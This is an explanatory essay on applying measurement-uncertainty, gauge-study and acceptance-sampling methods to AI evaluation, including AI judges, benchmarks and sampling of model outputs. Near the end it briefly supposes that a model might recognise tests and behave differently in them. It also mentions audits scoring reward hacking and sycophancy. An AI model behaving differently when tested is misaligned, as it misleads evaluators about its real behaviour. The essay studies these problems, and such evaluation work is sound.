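Tests of what a program must refuse should change one thing at a time. For example, a login page may have to reject wrong passwords and expired accounts. A test that tries a wrong password on an expired account will pass even if the programmer forgot to check expiry dates, because the wrong password alone gets the attempt rejected. A separate test with the right password on an expired account would reveal the omission. Similarly, a safety test that uses a request for something both illegal and obscene doesn't show which of the two an AI system would refuse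 on its own.

The analogy only partly applies to AI models. If a straight cylinder of 20.00 millimetres fits the hole, every thinner straight shaft of the same length will also fit, so one test covers infinitely many cases. But a model that solves a hard problem may fail an easier one, so no single test, however hard, can stand in for all the others.

### Guard bands and the burden of proof

The simplest decision rule uses the tolerance limits as acceptance limits. OIML calls this *simple acceptance* or *shared risk*, because the producer and the buyer share the consequences of wrong decisions. If an item's measured value is exactly at the limit, the decision to accept or reject it has about a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

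With a poor instrument, even a reading well inside the limits may mean little. In one of OIML's examples, the viscosity of a motor oil has to lie between 12.5 and 16.3 square millimetres per second. A sample reads 13.6, with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The probability that the oil conforms is

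Φ((16.3 − 13.6)/1.8) − Φ((12.5 − 13.6)/1.8) = 0.93 − 0.27 = 0.66.

A reading in the exact middle of the interval would raise this only to 0.71.

Simple acceptance therefore usually comes with a cap on the uncertainty. In legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales, one rule requires twice the standard uncertainty to be no more than a third of the largest error the law permits. OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) recognises that calculating the uncertainty is often difficult and expensive, and gives guidance on when inspectors can simplify the calculation or skip it.

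An inspector who wants more assurance can put a guard band inside the tolerance interval. The international standard ISO 14253-1 sets a default guard band of two standard uncertainties at each end. An item that reads exactly at an acceptance limit then has at most about a 2.3 per cent chance of being out of tolerance, assuming normal errors and little prior knowledge of the item. Even if the inspector knows nothing about the producer, an out-of-tolerance item has at most about a 2.3 per cent chance of passing a single measurement, provided the instrument's errors behave as its calibration indicates.

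Police use a guard band above the speed limit because a driver may challenge the ticket in court. In another of OIML's examples, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent and the speed limit is 100 kilometres per hour. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue a ticket only for readings of 107 or more.

The position of the guard band depends on who has to prove what. Suppose a company may release an AI model only after showing that its score on a test of dangerous abilities is below 50, while a regulator may ban the model only after showing that its score is above 50. If the standard uncertainty is 3 points and both use a guard band of twice that, or 6 points, the company needs a reading below 44 and the regulator needs one above 56. Between 44 and 56, neither can prove its case, so the outcome depends on what the law allows by default.

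*Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) distinguishes evaluating uncertainty, a technical task, from selecting a decision rule, a business decision about costs. This distinction is also useful for AI testing. An evaluator can report that a score is uncertain by 3 points, but that figure doesn't determine how much risk the public should bear.

### How good the instrument has to be

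Engineers compare an instrument's uncertainty with the tolerance through the *measurement capability index*. For a tolerance interval of width *T* and a standard uncertainty *u*, it is

*C*ₘ = *T*/(4*u*).

The 4 is used because, with normally distributed errors, an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of the reading, four in total, contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. OIML acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary, but states it explicitly. Older rules of thumb, such as requiring an instrument to be "four times" or "ten times" better than the tolerance, are sometimes ambiguous about which quantities they compare.

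For the fast ohmmeter in the resistor example, the tolerance interval is 0.4 ohms wide and the standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, so the index is 2.5. The viscosity test has an index of only about 0.5. At an index of 1, a reading must fall in roughly the middle tenth of the tolerance interval for the inspector to be 95 per cent sure that the item conforms.

If an essay needs a true mark between 60 and 100 to pass, the AI judge with a total uncertainty of 6.4 points has an index of about 1.6. A perfect judge would have an index of 2, and a higher index would require a tighter marking guide.

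A better instrument can benefit the producer more than the customer. OIML considers a process whose standard deviation is a sixth of the tolerance interval, with no guard band. Raising the index from 2 to 10 cuts false rejections from about 1.5 per cent of items to 0.07 per cent, but cuts false acceptances only from about 0.1 per cent to 0.04 per cent. To calculate the index, engineers need a figure for *u*, which they get partly from repeatability studies, in which the same people measure the same parts several times.

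### Calculating the two risks

How often an inspector makes each kind of mistake depends on what the producer makes as well as on the instrument. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability density of the true values that come out of production, and *h*(*y*|*x*) the density of readings *y* from an item whose true value is *x*. The chance that an item with true value *x* passes is

*A*(*x*) = ∫ *h*(*y*|*x*) d*y*, taken over all readings *y* between the acceptance limits.

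The two risks are then

consumer's risk = ∫ *g*(*x*) *A*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* outside the tolerance interval, and

producer's risk = ∫ *g*(*x*) [1 − *A*(*x*)] d*x*, taken over all *x* inside it.

For each kind of bad item, the first formula multiplies how often production makes it by its chance of passing, then adds up the results. The second does the same for good items and their chance of failing.

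For the resistors, let *x* be the difference from 1,500 ohms. The tolerance limits are then ±0.2 and the acceptance limits ±0.18. The true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the meter's errors follow one with a standard deviation of 0.04, so

*A*(*x*) = Φ((0.18 − *x*)/0.04) − Φ((−0.18 − *x*)/0.04).

A resistor of 1,500.10 ohms passes 98 per cent of the time. One exactly on the tolerance limit of 1,500.20 ohms passes 31 per cent of the time, and one of 1,500.24 ohms passes 7 per cent.

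The tolerance limits lie 0.2/0.12, or 1.67, standard deviations from the centre of production, so about 90 resistors in 100 are good. The two risks have no exact formula, but numerical integration gives 1 per cent for the consumer's risk and 7 per cent for the producer's risk. These match the earlier counts, in which 84 of every 100 resistors pass, including one bad one, and 7 good ones fail.

That one bad resistor is 1 per cent of all the resistors made, about 1.2 per cent of those shipped, and about 10 per cent of the bad ones. The formula for consumer's risk gives the first figure, but a buyer probably cares more about the second.

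OIML itself mixes up such figures in another example, about ball bearings. Without inspection, 4.2 per cent of the bearings would wobble too much. To reduce the consumer's risk to 0.1 per cent, the manufacturer accepts only bearings that read below about 1.7 micrometres, although the tolerance limit is 2. The producer's risk is then about 7.5 per cent. OIML takes this to mean that 75 of every 1,000 rejected bearings are good, but its formula means that 75 of every 1,000 bearings made are good and get rejected. About 41 bad bearings per 1,000 made are also rejected, so nearly two thirds of the rejected bearings are good.

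The same integrals can show what other guard bands would do for the resistors:

| Guard band at each end | Bad resistors shipped, per 1,000 made | Good resistors scrapped, per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 37 |
| 0.02 ohms | 10 | 69 |
| 0.08 ohms | 0.5 | 248 |

A 0.02-ohm guard band keeps about 9 bad resistors from customers and scraps 32 more good ones. It pays off if shipping a bad resistor costs more than about three and a half times as much as scrapping a good one. Widening the guard band to 0.08 ohms, the default of two standard uncertainties, stops about 9 more bad resistors but scraps nearly 180 more good ones. The wider band is worth it only if shipping a bad resistor costs more than about 19 times as much as scrapping a good one, which is plausible for a pacemaker but not for a toaster.

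### What the calculation takes for granted

OIML limits its procedures to items judged on a single numerical property, defined in enough detail to have essentially one true value. The item either conforms or doesn't, and the inspector either accepts or rejects it. OIML expects the procedures to extend to several properties. Each row of the strawberry table would then need its own uncertainty, and the inspector would have to know how the errors in different rows are related. The essay judge has a more basic problem, because an essay may have no single true mark when the definitional uncertainty is 5 points.

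OIML also assumes that the inspector has corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects, such as a meter that always reads 0.01 ohms too high, leaving only scatter, which the formulas can handle. False acceptances caused by this scatter alone are therefore fairly mild. About nine tenths of the bad resistors that pass are within 0.04 ohms of the tolerance limit, a difference most customers would never notice.

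Unrecognised systematic effects can be much worse. Melamine added over 6 grams of apparent protein to each litre of watered milk, far more than any guard band based on the scatter of the nitrogen test would have covered. An AI judge that overrates long or confident answers makes a similar systematic error. A tester who knows about the bias can try to correct for it, but a guard band based on run-to-run variation in the scores won't cover it.

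Finally, the formulas need *g*(*x*), the spread of what the producer makes. The resistor supplier got it from a sample of the machine's output and assumed the machine would carry on in the same way. OIML requires the process to be stable and free of drift. If the machine's standard deviation doubled to 0.24 ohms and nobody changed the inspection, the share of shipped resistors that are bad would rise from about 1.2 to 3.2 per cent.

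Knowing the production process also changes how to interpret a single reading. Suppose a resistor reads 1,500.18 ohms. Going by the meter alone, it has a 31 per cent chance of being above the tolerance limit. But the machine makes many more resistors near 1,500 ohms than far from it, so a high reading often comes from a resistor that is within tolerance but was measured too high. Using Bayes' theorem to combine the reading with this knowledge of the process gives a best estimate of 1,500.16 ohms and lowers the chance to about 16 per cent. The lower figure is justified only if the resistor really came from that machine.

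A developer could estimate *g*(*x*) for an AI system by having experts examine a few hundred of its outputs much more closely than the routine test does. The estimate may stop being valid when the developer updates the model or users give it new kinds of tasks, and it becomes useless if a producer aims at the acceptance limit. If an AI has never made a strawberry before, the developer has no earlier outputs from which to estimate *g*(*x*).

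## Checking whether the gauge is good enough

The risk calculations for the resistors used an assumed standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms for the meter. Factories usually get part of such a figure from a *gauge study*, which shows how much of the variation in readings comes from the parts and how much from the measuring.

### Splitting the variation

The engineer begins by collecting parts, say ten, from across the whole range that the process produces. Three operators measure each part three times, in random order and without seeing their earlier readings. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a guide from a maker of statistical software, explains how to split the variance of the 90 readings:

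total variance = part + operator + operator × part + repeat.

The repeat term measures *repeatability*, the scatter among one operator's readings of one part. The operator term is large if one person reads higher than the others on average. The operator × part term is large if people differ only on certain parts, perhaps because one of them squeezes soft parts harder. These last two terms together measure *reproducibility*. The part term is the real difference between parts, which the gauge is supposed to detect.

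Suppose the standard deviations are 1.0 for the parts, 0.3 for repeatability and 0.2 for reproducibility. Variances add, so the gauge's spread is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36, and the total spread is √(1.0² + 0.36²), or 1.06. The gauge's spread is 34 per cent of the total. Engineers also estimate how many groups the gauge can reliably sort the parts into by multiplying the ratio of part spread to gauge spread by 1.41 and rounding down. Here the product is 3.9, so the estimate is three groups.

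By the car industry's usual rules, a gauge is good if the standard deviation of its error is under 10 per cent of the total standard deviation, and unacceptable if it is over 30 per cent. It should also distinguish at least five categories. This gauge fails both tests. It contributes only 11.5 per cent of the variance, which sounds much better, so it is worth checking whether a report compares standard deviations or variances.

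Averaging several readings can rescue the gauge, but it matters who takes them:

| Readings averaged for each part | Gauge spread | Share of total spread | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.36 | 34% | 3 |
| Four by one operator | 0.25 | 24% | 5 |
| One by each of four operators | 0.18 | 18% | 7 |

However often a single operator repeats the measurement, the gauge spread never falls below 0.2, because the operator's own habits stay the same.

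The result also depends on the choice of parts. If the engineer had picked ten very similar parts, with a spread of 0.3, the same gauge would have accounted for 77 per cent of the total and distinguished only one category.

A gauge that is too coarse for one purpose may be good enough for another. JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis* gives an example in which the parts have a standard deviation of 1, the gauge's repeatability is 0.47 and the tolerance interval is 10 units wide. Six times the repeatability is 28 per cent of the tolerance, which is just about acceptable. But the repeatability is also 43 per cent of the total spread of the measurements, so the gauge is much better for checking whether a part is within tolerance than for distinguishing two ordinary parts.

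### Bias, drift and pass/fail gauges

Repeating measurements and changing operators reveal scatter. To find *bias*, an engineer needs parts whose values are known from another source. In another of JMP's examples, an automated tool measured five parts three times each, and a more accurate method that destroys the parts then supplied the reference values. The tool was significantly off for four of the five parts, and its error changed with the size of the part. This second fault, a lack of *linearity*, means that subtracting the same correction from every reading won't work.

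To detect *drift*, the engineer measures the same reference part every morning and plots the readings on a control chart marked with limits for ordinary scatter. A run of slowly rising readings suggests that the gauge has changed.

A pass/fail gauge gives no numbers to average, so engineers run an *agreement study*. Several inspectors judge the same parts, preferably with many borderline ones among them, and the engineer compares their verdicts with each other and with the right answers. Plain percentages of agreement can flatter the inspectors. If two inspectors each pass 90 parts out of 100 at random, they will agree on about 82 by luck. If they actually agree on 90, a common index called *kappa* counts the improvement over luck as a share of the largest possible improvement:

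κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

That figure seems fair, since each inspector failed ten parts and they agreed on only five of them.

### AI judges as gauges

In a gauge study of an AI judge, the parts are the answers, essays or programs to be scored, the operators are different judge models and differently worded prompts, and the repeats are further calls with the same request.

An AI judge's scores can vary a good deal when it scores the same answer repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Measurement error made up 23 per cent of the variance for the better judge and 42 per cent for the other. As shares of the total standard deviation, these are 48 and 65 per cent, far over the car industry's limit. A single score was reliable only to within about 1.2 points. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark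 for the German public sector, averages one judge's scores over many answers, which makes the noise small compared with the full range of model scores. The noise is still about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the benchmark can only sort models into broad tiers.

Extra calls to the same judge are a cheap way to reduce this scatter, but they leave the choice of judge untouched. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured both. Three judge models decided whether 141 answers from four AI systems were safe, with five wordings of the prompt and eight repeats. Messing then calculated where the uncertainty in the average safety score came from:

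| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge model | 43.8% |
| Choice of answers to judge | 20.8% |
| Judges differing over particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt by itself | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls | under 0.5% |

The answers count as a source of error here because the average is meant to hold for other answers of the same kind too. Repeated calls contribute so little partly because the study averaged over so many of them. The three rows that involve the judges add up to 73 per cent, or between 68 and 83 per cent if any one judge is left out. Three judges are too few to estimate reliably how much judges in general differ, so another panel could easily give different figures.

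Leaving out the prompts, the variance of an average over *N* answers, *M* judges and *R* repeats is

*V*(answer)/*N* + *V*(judge)/*M* + *V*(answer × judge)/(*NM*) + *V*(repeat)/(*NMR*).

The second term doesn't contain *N*. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark size, which is that collecting more items never removes the disagreement between judges. With a single judge, more answers only give a more precise estimate of that judge's opinion. Messing demonstrated this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from one judge and one prompt, should contain the average over all judges and prompts 95 per cent of the time. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78 per cent of the time, less often than with fewer matches.

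For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Running all the prompts and repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over judges and prompts also raised agreement with human voters from 67 to 72.5 per cent when the judges gave scores, but by little more than one percentage point when they picked the better answer.

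The operators in a gauge study have to be doing the same job. In a multiple-choice test, Messing excluded a prompt that did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3 per cent to 70 per cent. An apparently harmless change can also matter. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) found that reordering the candidates changed between 47 and 63 per cent of the verdicts from three small open judges.

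Many of these judges are old or small, but more recent ones also disagree. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 scored how badly AI systems had behaved in test conversations. Their agreement was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The correlation between GLM's and Kimi's rankings of the conversations was about 0.9, while MiniMax's correlations with the other two were between 0.60 and 0.73. A factory would check the technique of an operator who disagreed with two others, though that operator may be the one who is right.

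### Two standards of reliability

Researchers who study AI judges often borrow thresholds from psychology that are much more lenient than those for factory gauges. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with a method designed for school exams. The method treats the quality of each answer as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the judge's ratings under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

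They required a *reliability* of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70 per cent of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences. The other 30 per cent of the variance amounts to 55 per cent of the total spread, measured as a standard deviation. A judge would need a reliability of 0.91 to meet the car industry's limit of 30 per cent of the spread, and 0.99 to count as a "good" gauge. They also required that a measure of how tightly the ratings grouped answers of similar quality vary by no more than 10 per cent between prompts.

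No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o judged the fluency of summaries well, with a reliability of 0.90 and a variation of 6 per cent. All seven judges did badly at deciding whether a line of dialogue was understandable, with reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. Some faults were easy to fix. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability at judging how natural a dialogue sounded rose from 0.57 to 0.95. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to wording.

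The judges of AI-generated images had high reliabilities, from 0.80 to 0.96, but they were very sensitive to the prompt, and their ratings barely correlated with people's. A judge can therefore have high reliability while measuring something other than what people mean by quality. Each reliability figure also comes from a single judge model, so it leaves out the differences between models, which were the largest source of error in Messing's study.

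### A judge that failed its entry test

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether an AI judge can tell from the first part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. Before starting, they registered the standards the judge would have to meet. The judge failed to meet them, so they never ran the main experiment.

In the first campaign, the judge read four solutions to each arithmetic problem and gave each a probability of being correct. When the researchers repeated the request, these probabilities typically changed by only 0.007, but the order of the four solutions was less stable. The typical rank correlation between the first ranking and the repeat was 0.40, below the 0.90 that Zhu and Zhang had required (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

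The two results are compatible because the solutions hardly differed. In about 84 per cent of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between neighbouring probabilities was typically 0.0000000003. The parts in the gauge study had almost no range, so tiny changes in the readings changed their order. More repeats wouldn't have helped much. In a simulation with 500 samples for every probability, which would have taken 748,000 calls, the judge still failed in all 500 trials.

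In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidates. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent the same requests again a day later. They required 99 identical rankings and got 78. The shortfall came from the judge's poor repeatability within a day rather than from drift. When they repeated the requests several times within a day, they found almost the same agreement, 80.5 per cent on the same day and 80 per cent between days.

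Repeated judgements from four providers' models agreed between 74 and 88 per cent of the time. A likely reason for the disagreement is that commercial providers process many users' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. On the researchers' own server, set up to avoid this problem, agreement was about 99 per cent when the server was quiet and 89 per cent when it was busy. The researchers could not establish that the same thing happens inside the providers' systems.

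Whether 78 per cent exact agreement is good enough depends on the use. The same repeats produced the same winner 95 times out of 100 and put 98.6 per cent of pairs in the same order. Requiring all ten places to match is too strict for someone who only needs the winner. Zhu and Zhang had committed to that strict criterion beforehand and didn't relax it afterwards. Averaging looks promising here, unlike in the first campaign. In their simulation, combining five rankings at a time raised exact agreement to about 98 per cent.

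They also checked the judge's linearity by planting errors of known size in the solutions. The judge could separate wrong solutions from right ones, but its scores depended on the kind of error, not its size, so using such a judge to rank solutions by how wrong they are would be a mistake.

Their main advice is to run a small gauge study before setting any threshold. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the calls they made would have been enough to show that neither standard could be met.

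### Questions that vary and answers that vary

Benchmarks with an answer key need no judge, but a model's score still varies for more than one reason. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a score could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions.

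If a model always answers the same 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, with no uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger set, 50 per cent is also an estimate of the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the larger set. That estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and asking the same questions again won't reduce the error. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

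Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of tasks on which the tested models scored about 83 per cent on average. One set has questions about small tables of penguins, and the other has questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same question in the penguin set than in the logic set, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore do better to add new questions to the penguin set and to spend relatively more on repeating questions in the logic set.

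This method gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions. It can also reveal problems with the benchmark. On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty for AI systems. Either different questions are hard for people and AI systems, or the writers' ratings were wrong.

### Test suites against maintainers

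A software test suite is a pass/fail gauge. If the goal is code that a project can use, the natural reference is the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge.

In METR's first comparison, a small one reported in *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the tests written for the original human solutions. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes), including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four came with inadequate tests of their own, and one also lacked some core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed.

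METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better reviewers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. The share of patches the maintainers would have merged was, on average, 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

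But the maintainers' judgments were noisy too. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the average difference to 24.2 points. Even so, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Not all of these are test errors. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and a better suite might have caught those. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests weren't designed to measure. METR also checked 27 issues for the opposite error and found that the tests rejected good patches for only one. METR points out that the AI systems had a single attempt, while human developers can revise their work after feedback, so better prompting might close much of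 the gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Test suites can drift even if nobody edits them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions had entered training data. A model that has seen a solution gets a higher reading than an equally able model that hasn't. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark.

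### Correcting a pass rate

If an agreement study has found how often a pass/fail gauge makes each kind of mistake, an evaluator can correct its overall pass rate. The *sensitivity* *s* is the share of good items that pass, and the *specificity* *c* is the share of bad items that fail. If a share *p* of the items is really good, the gauge passes a share

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*),

made up of good items that it passes rightly and bad ones that it passes wrongly. Solving for *p* gives

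*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose an AI judge passes 95 per cent of good answers and fails 70 per cent of bad ones. If it passes 60 per cent of a new batch, the estimated share of good answers in that batch is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 46 per cent.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.65 turns a standard error of 3 points in the pass rate into 4.6 points. Errors in the specificity matter even more. If the true specificity is 60 per cent, the estimate drops to 36 per cent, and if it is 80 per cent, the estimate rises to 53. A judge that passes good and bad answers equally often makes the denominator zero, and its verdicts can't be used to estimate the share of good answers. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If this judge passed only 25 per cent of a batch, the estimated share of good answers would be below zero. That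 can happen by chance in a small batch, but in a large one it shows that the error rates don't apply.

METR's division by 0.68 is the same correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that all the human patches were good, that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Under these assumptions, a merge rate of 34 per cent is corrected to 50 per cent. If maintainers accepted one bad patch in ten, it would be corrected to 41 per cent.

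The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. We can know that 46 per cent of the answers are good without knowing which of the 60 per cent that passed are bad.

### Errors that all the judges share

A gauge study finds errors by looking for disagreement, so it misses any error that all the operators share. A shared error can even make the gauge look better. In the example at the start, the gauge accounted for 34 per cent of the total spread and distinguished three categories. Suppose now that the parts are essays, the operators are AI judges that all prefer longer essays, and length is unrelated to quality. If length affects the scores as much as quality does, the study will treat both effects as real differences between essays. The apparent part spread rises from 1.0 to 1.41, the gauge's share falls to 25 per cent, and the number of categories rises to five, so the judges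 pass the test for categories because of their bias.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of nine judges have a correlation of 0.44 with one another, their average is no more precise than that of two independent judges.

Making judges agree doesn't necessarily make them right, either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a large experiment in which AI judges' marking instructions were clarified without using human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its *construct validity*, which is whether it measures what it is meant to. The remedy is to alter items in known ways. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the layout, and it should change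 when an edit introduces a serious mistake. Many studies check only that the verdict stays the same, a test that a judge would pass by giving every answer the same mark.

Such tests, like comparisons with human experts, supply the reference values that a bias study needs, but they cover only the kinds of item that somebody thought to include. Messing gives the example of a toxic-language benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech and so could give very precise scores while missing it entirely.

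The same limit applies to sensitivity and specificity when the judge grades a new AI system. The system's bad answers may be more persuasive than those in the agreement study, particularly if it is more capable than the judge. Suppose 46 per cent of the new system's answers are good, the same as for the old one, but the judge fails only half of the bad ones instead of 70 per cent. The judge will then pass 71 per cent of the answers. An evaluator who corrects that figure with the old error rates will conclude that 63 per cent are good and report an improvement of 17 points, although the new system is no better. To notice the mistake, the evaluator would have to repeat the agreement study on the new system's answers, with reviewers who can still tell which are bad.

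## Accepting work from samples and repeated tests

Few reviewers can still tell a bad answer from a good one, so an evaluator has to decide how many answers to show them. Factory inspectors face the same decision when testing every item would cost too much or destroy the product. They test a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result, a method engineers call *acceptance sampling*.

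### Sampling a batch

The simplest plan draws *n* items at random from a batch, tests them, and accepts the batch if no more than *c* of them fail. The number *c* is the *acceptance number*. If production makes bad items independently at a rate *p*, the chance of acceptance is

*P*(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Plotting this chance against *p* gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, which shows how well the plan separates good production from bad.

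Inspectors mostly take *n* and *c* from published tables. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, trace the most common ones, in the international standard ISO 2859-1, back to a compromise between US Army and Navy schemes from the Second World War. The inspector looks up the size of the batch and the *acceptance quality limit*, which is the worst defect rate the buyer will tolerate. For 1,200 items and a limit of 1 per cent, normal inspection tests 80 items and allows two failures. The formula then gives this curve:

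| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 1% |

The plan favours producers. A producer who only just meets the limit rarely has a batch rejected, but more than half the batches from a producer at three times the limit also pass. A batch that barely passes has two failures in a sample of 80, or 2.5 per cent, which is already over the limit. By the formulas of Göb and colleagues, a buyer with no earlier information should put the chance that such a batch exceeds the limit at about 95 per cent. If past production suggests an average of 0.3 per cent bad items, the chance is still about 60 per cent.

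The buyer's protection comes largely from *switching rules*, which make inspection depend on the producer's recent record. Under the 1999 edition of the standard, two rejections within five consecutive batches triggered tightened inspection. With the 80-item plan, the chance of triggering it in the first five batches is about 2 per cent for a producer with 1 per cent defective items and 72 per cent for one with 3 per cent. If quality doesn't recover, the inspector stops accepting batches on samples. If the record is consistently good, the inspector takes smaller samples, and the third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a further step of skipping some randomly chosen batches.

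Some rules fix points on the curve directly. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) analyses the European requirement for measuring instruments. Under that requirement, the defect rate at which a plan accepts 95 per cent of batches must be below 1 per cent, and the rate at which it accepts 5 per cent must be below 7 per cent. The 80-item plan narrowly fails the second condition, because it would accept about 7.5 per cent of batches with a 7 per cent defect rate.

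### When no item fails

For serious defects, buyers often want a plan with an acceptance number of zero. If each item is bad with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent items are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below some small number *b*, the inspector needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *b*. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(*b*)/ln(1 − *p*).

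With *b* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.07, so it takes 299 clean items to show with 95 per cent confidence that the defect rate is under 1 per cent. Showing that it is under 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the required number is roughly 3/*p*. Showing that the rate is under one in a million therefore takes about three million clean items.

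The 95 per cent describes the plan rather than the product, and means that a product with a defect rate of 1 per cent would pass fewer than 5 times in 100. After a pass, the buyer's confidence should also depend on what they knew beforehand, as with the batches that barely passed.

Plans this strict also reject good producers. A producer with a defect rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, passes the 299-item test only 22 per cent of the time. An inspector who wants to allow one failure must say so before testing and test 473 items. If the inspector decides to allow it only after seeing a failure among 299 items, the stated confidence no longer holds.

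If the test destroys the item, as slicing does with strawberries, the buyer gets only the untested ones. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) checks the plans in ISO 2859-2, a companion standard for isolated batches. When prior knowledge was included in the calculation, the recommended samples for batches of 55 to 500 items were too small to keep the risk below 10 per cent that the untested remainder of an accepted batch was bad.

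### Sampling the output of an AI system

These calculations hold only if the sample is drawn at random from the same production that the buyer will receive. An evaluator can draw at random from last month's requests to a language model, but next month's requests may differ. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests concern tax law, that the model gets a fifth of those wrong, and that it makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 0.4 per cent. If a tax adviser's office starts using it and the share of tax questions rises to 20 per cent, the failure rate becomes 4 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. The problem is worse if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because then even a very large sample contains none of its ordinary behaviour.

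Like OIML's risk formulas, they need a stable process. ISO wants inspectors to treat different production processes separately, and a model update, a rewritten system prompt or an added tool could each count as a new process. Developers make such changes so often that a system may never build the long record that justifies reduced inspection.

Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Evaluators often multiply their test cases by rewording them. Suppose they take 30 topics, word each in ten ways, and find no failures in 300 answers. If wording makes no difference to whether the model fails, they have only 30 independent results. The zero-failure formula then rules out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent, whereas 300 independent results would rule out rates above 1 per cent. One worn tool in a factory can also spoil many items, but a language model's flaws are in every copy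 of it, so the same request can go wrong for all its users on the same day.

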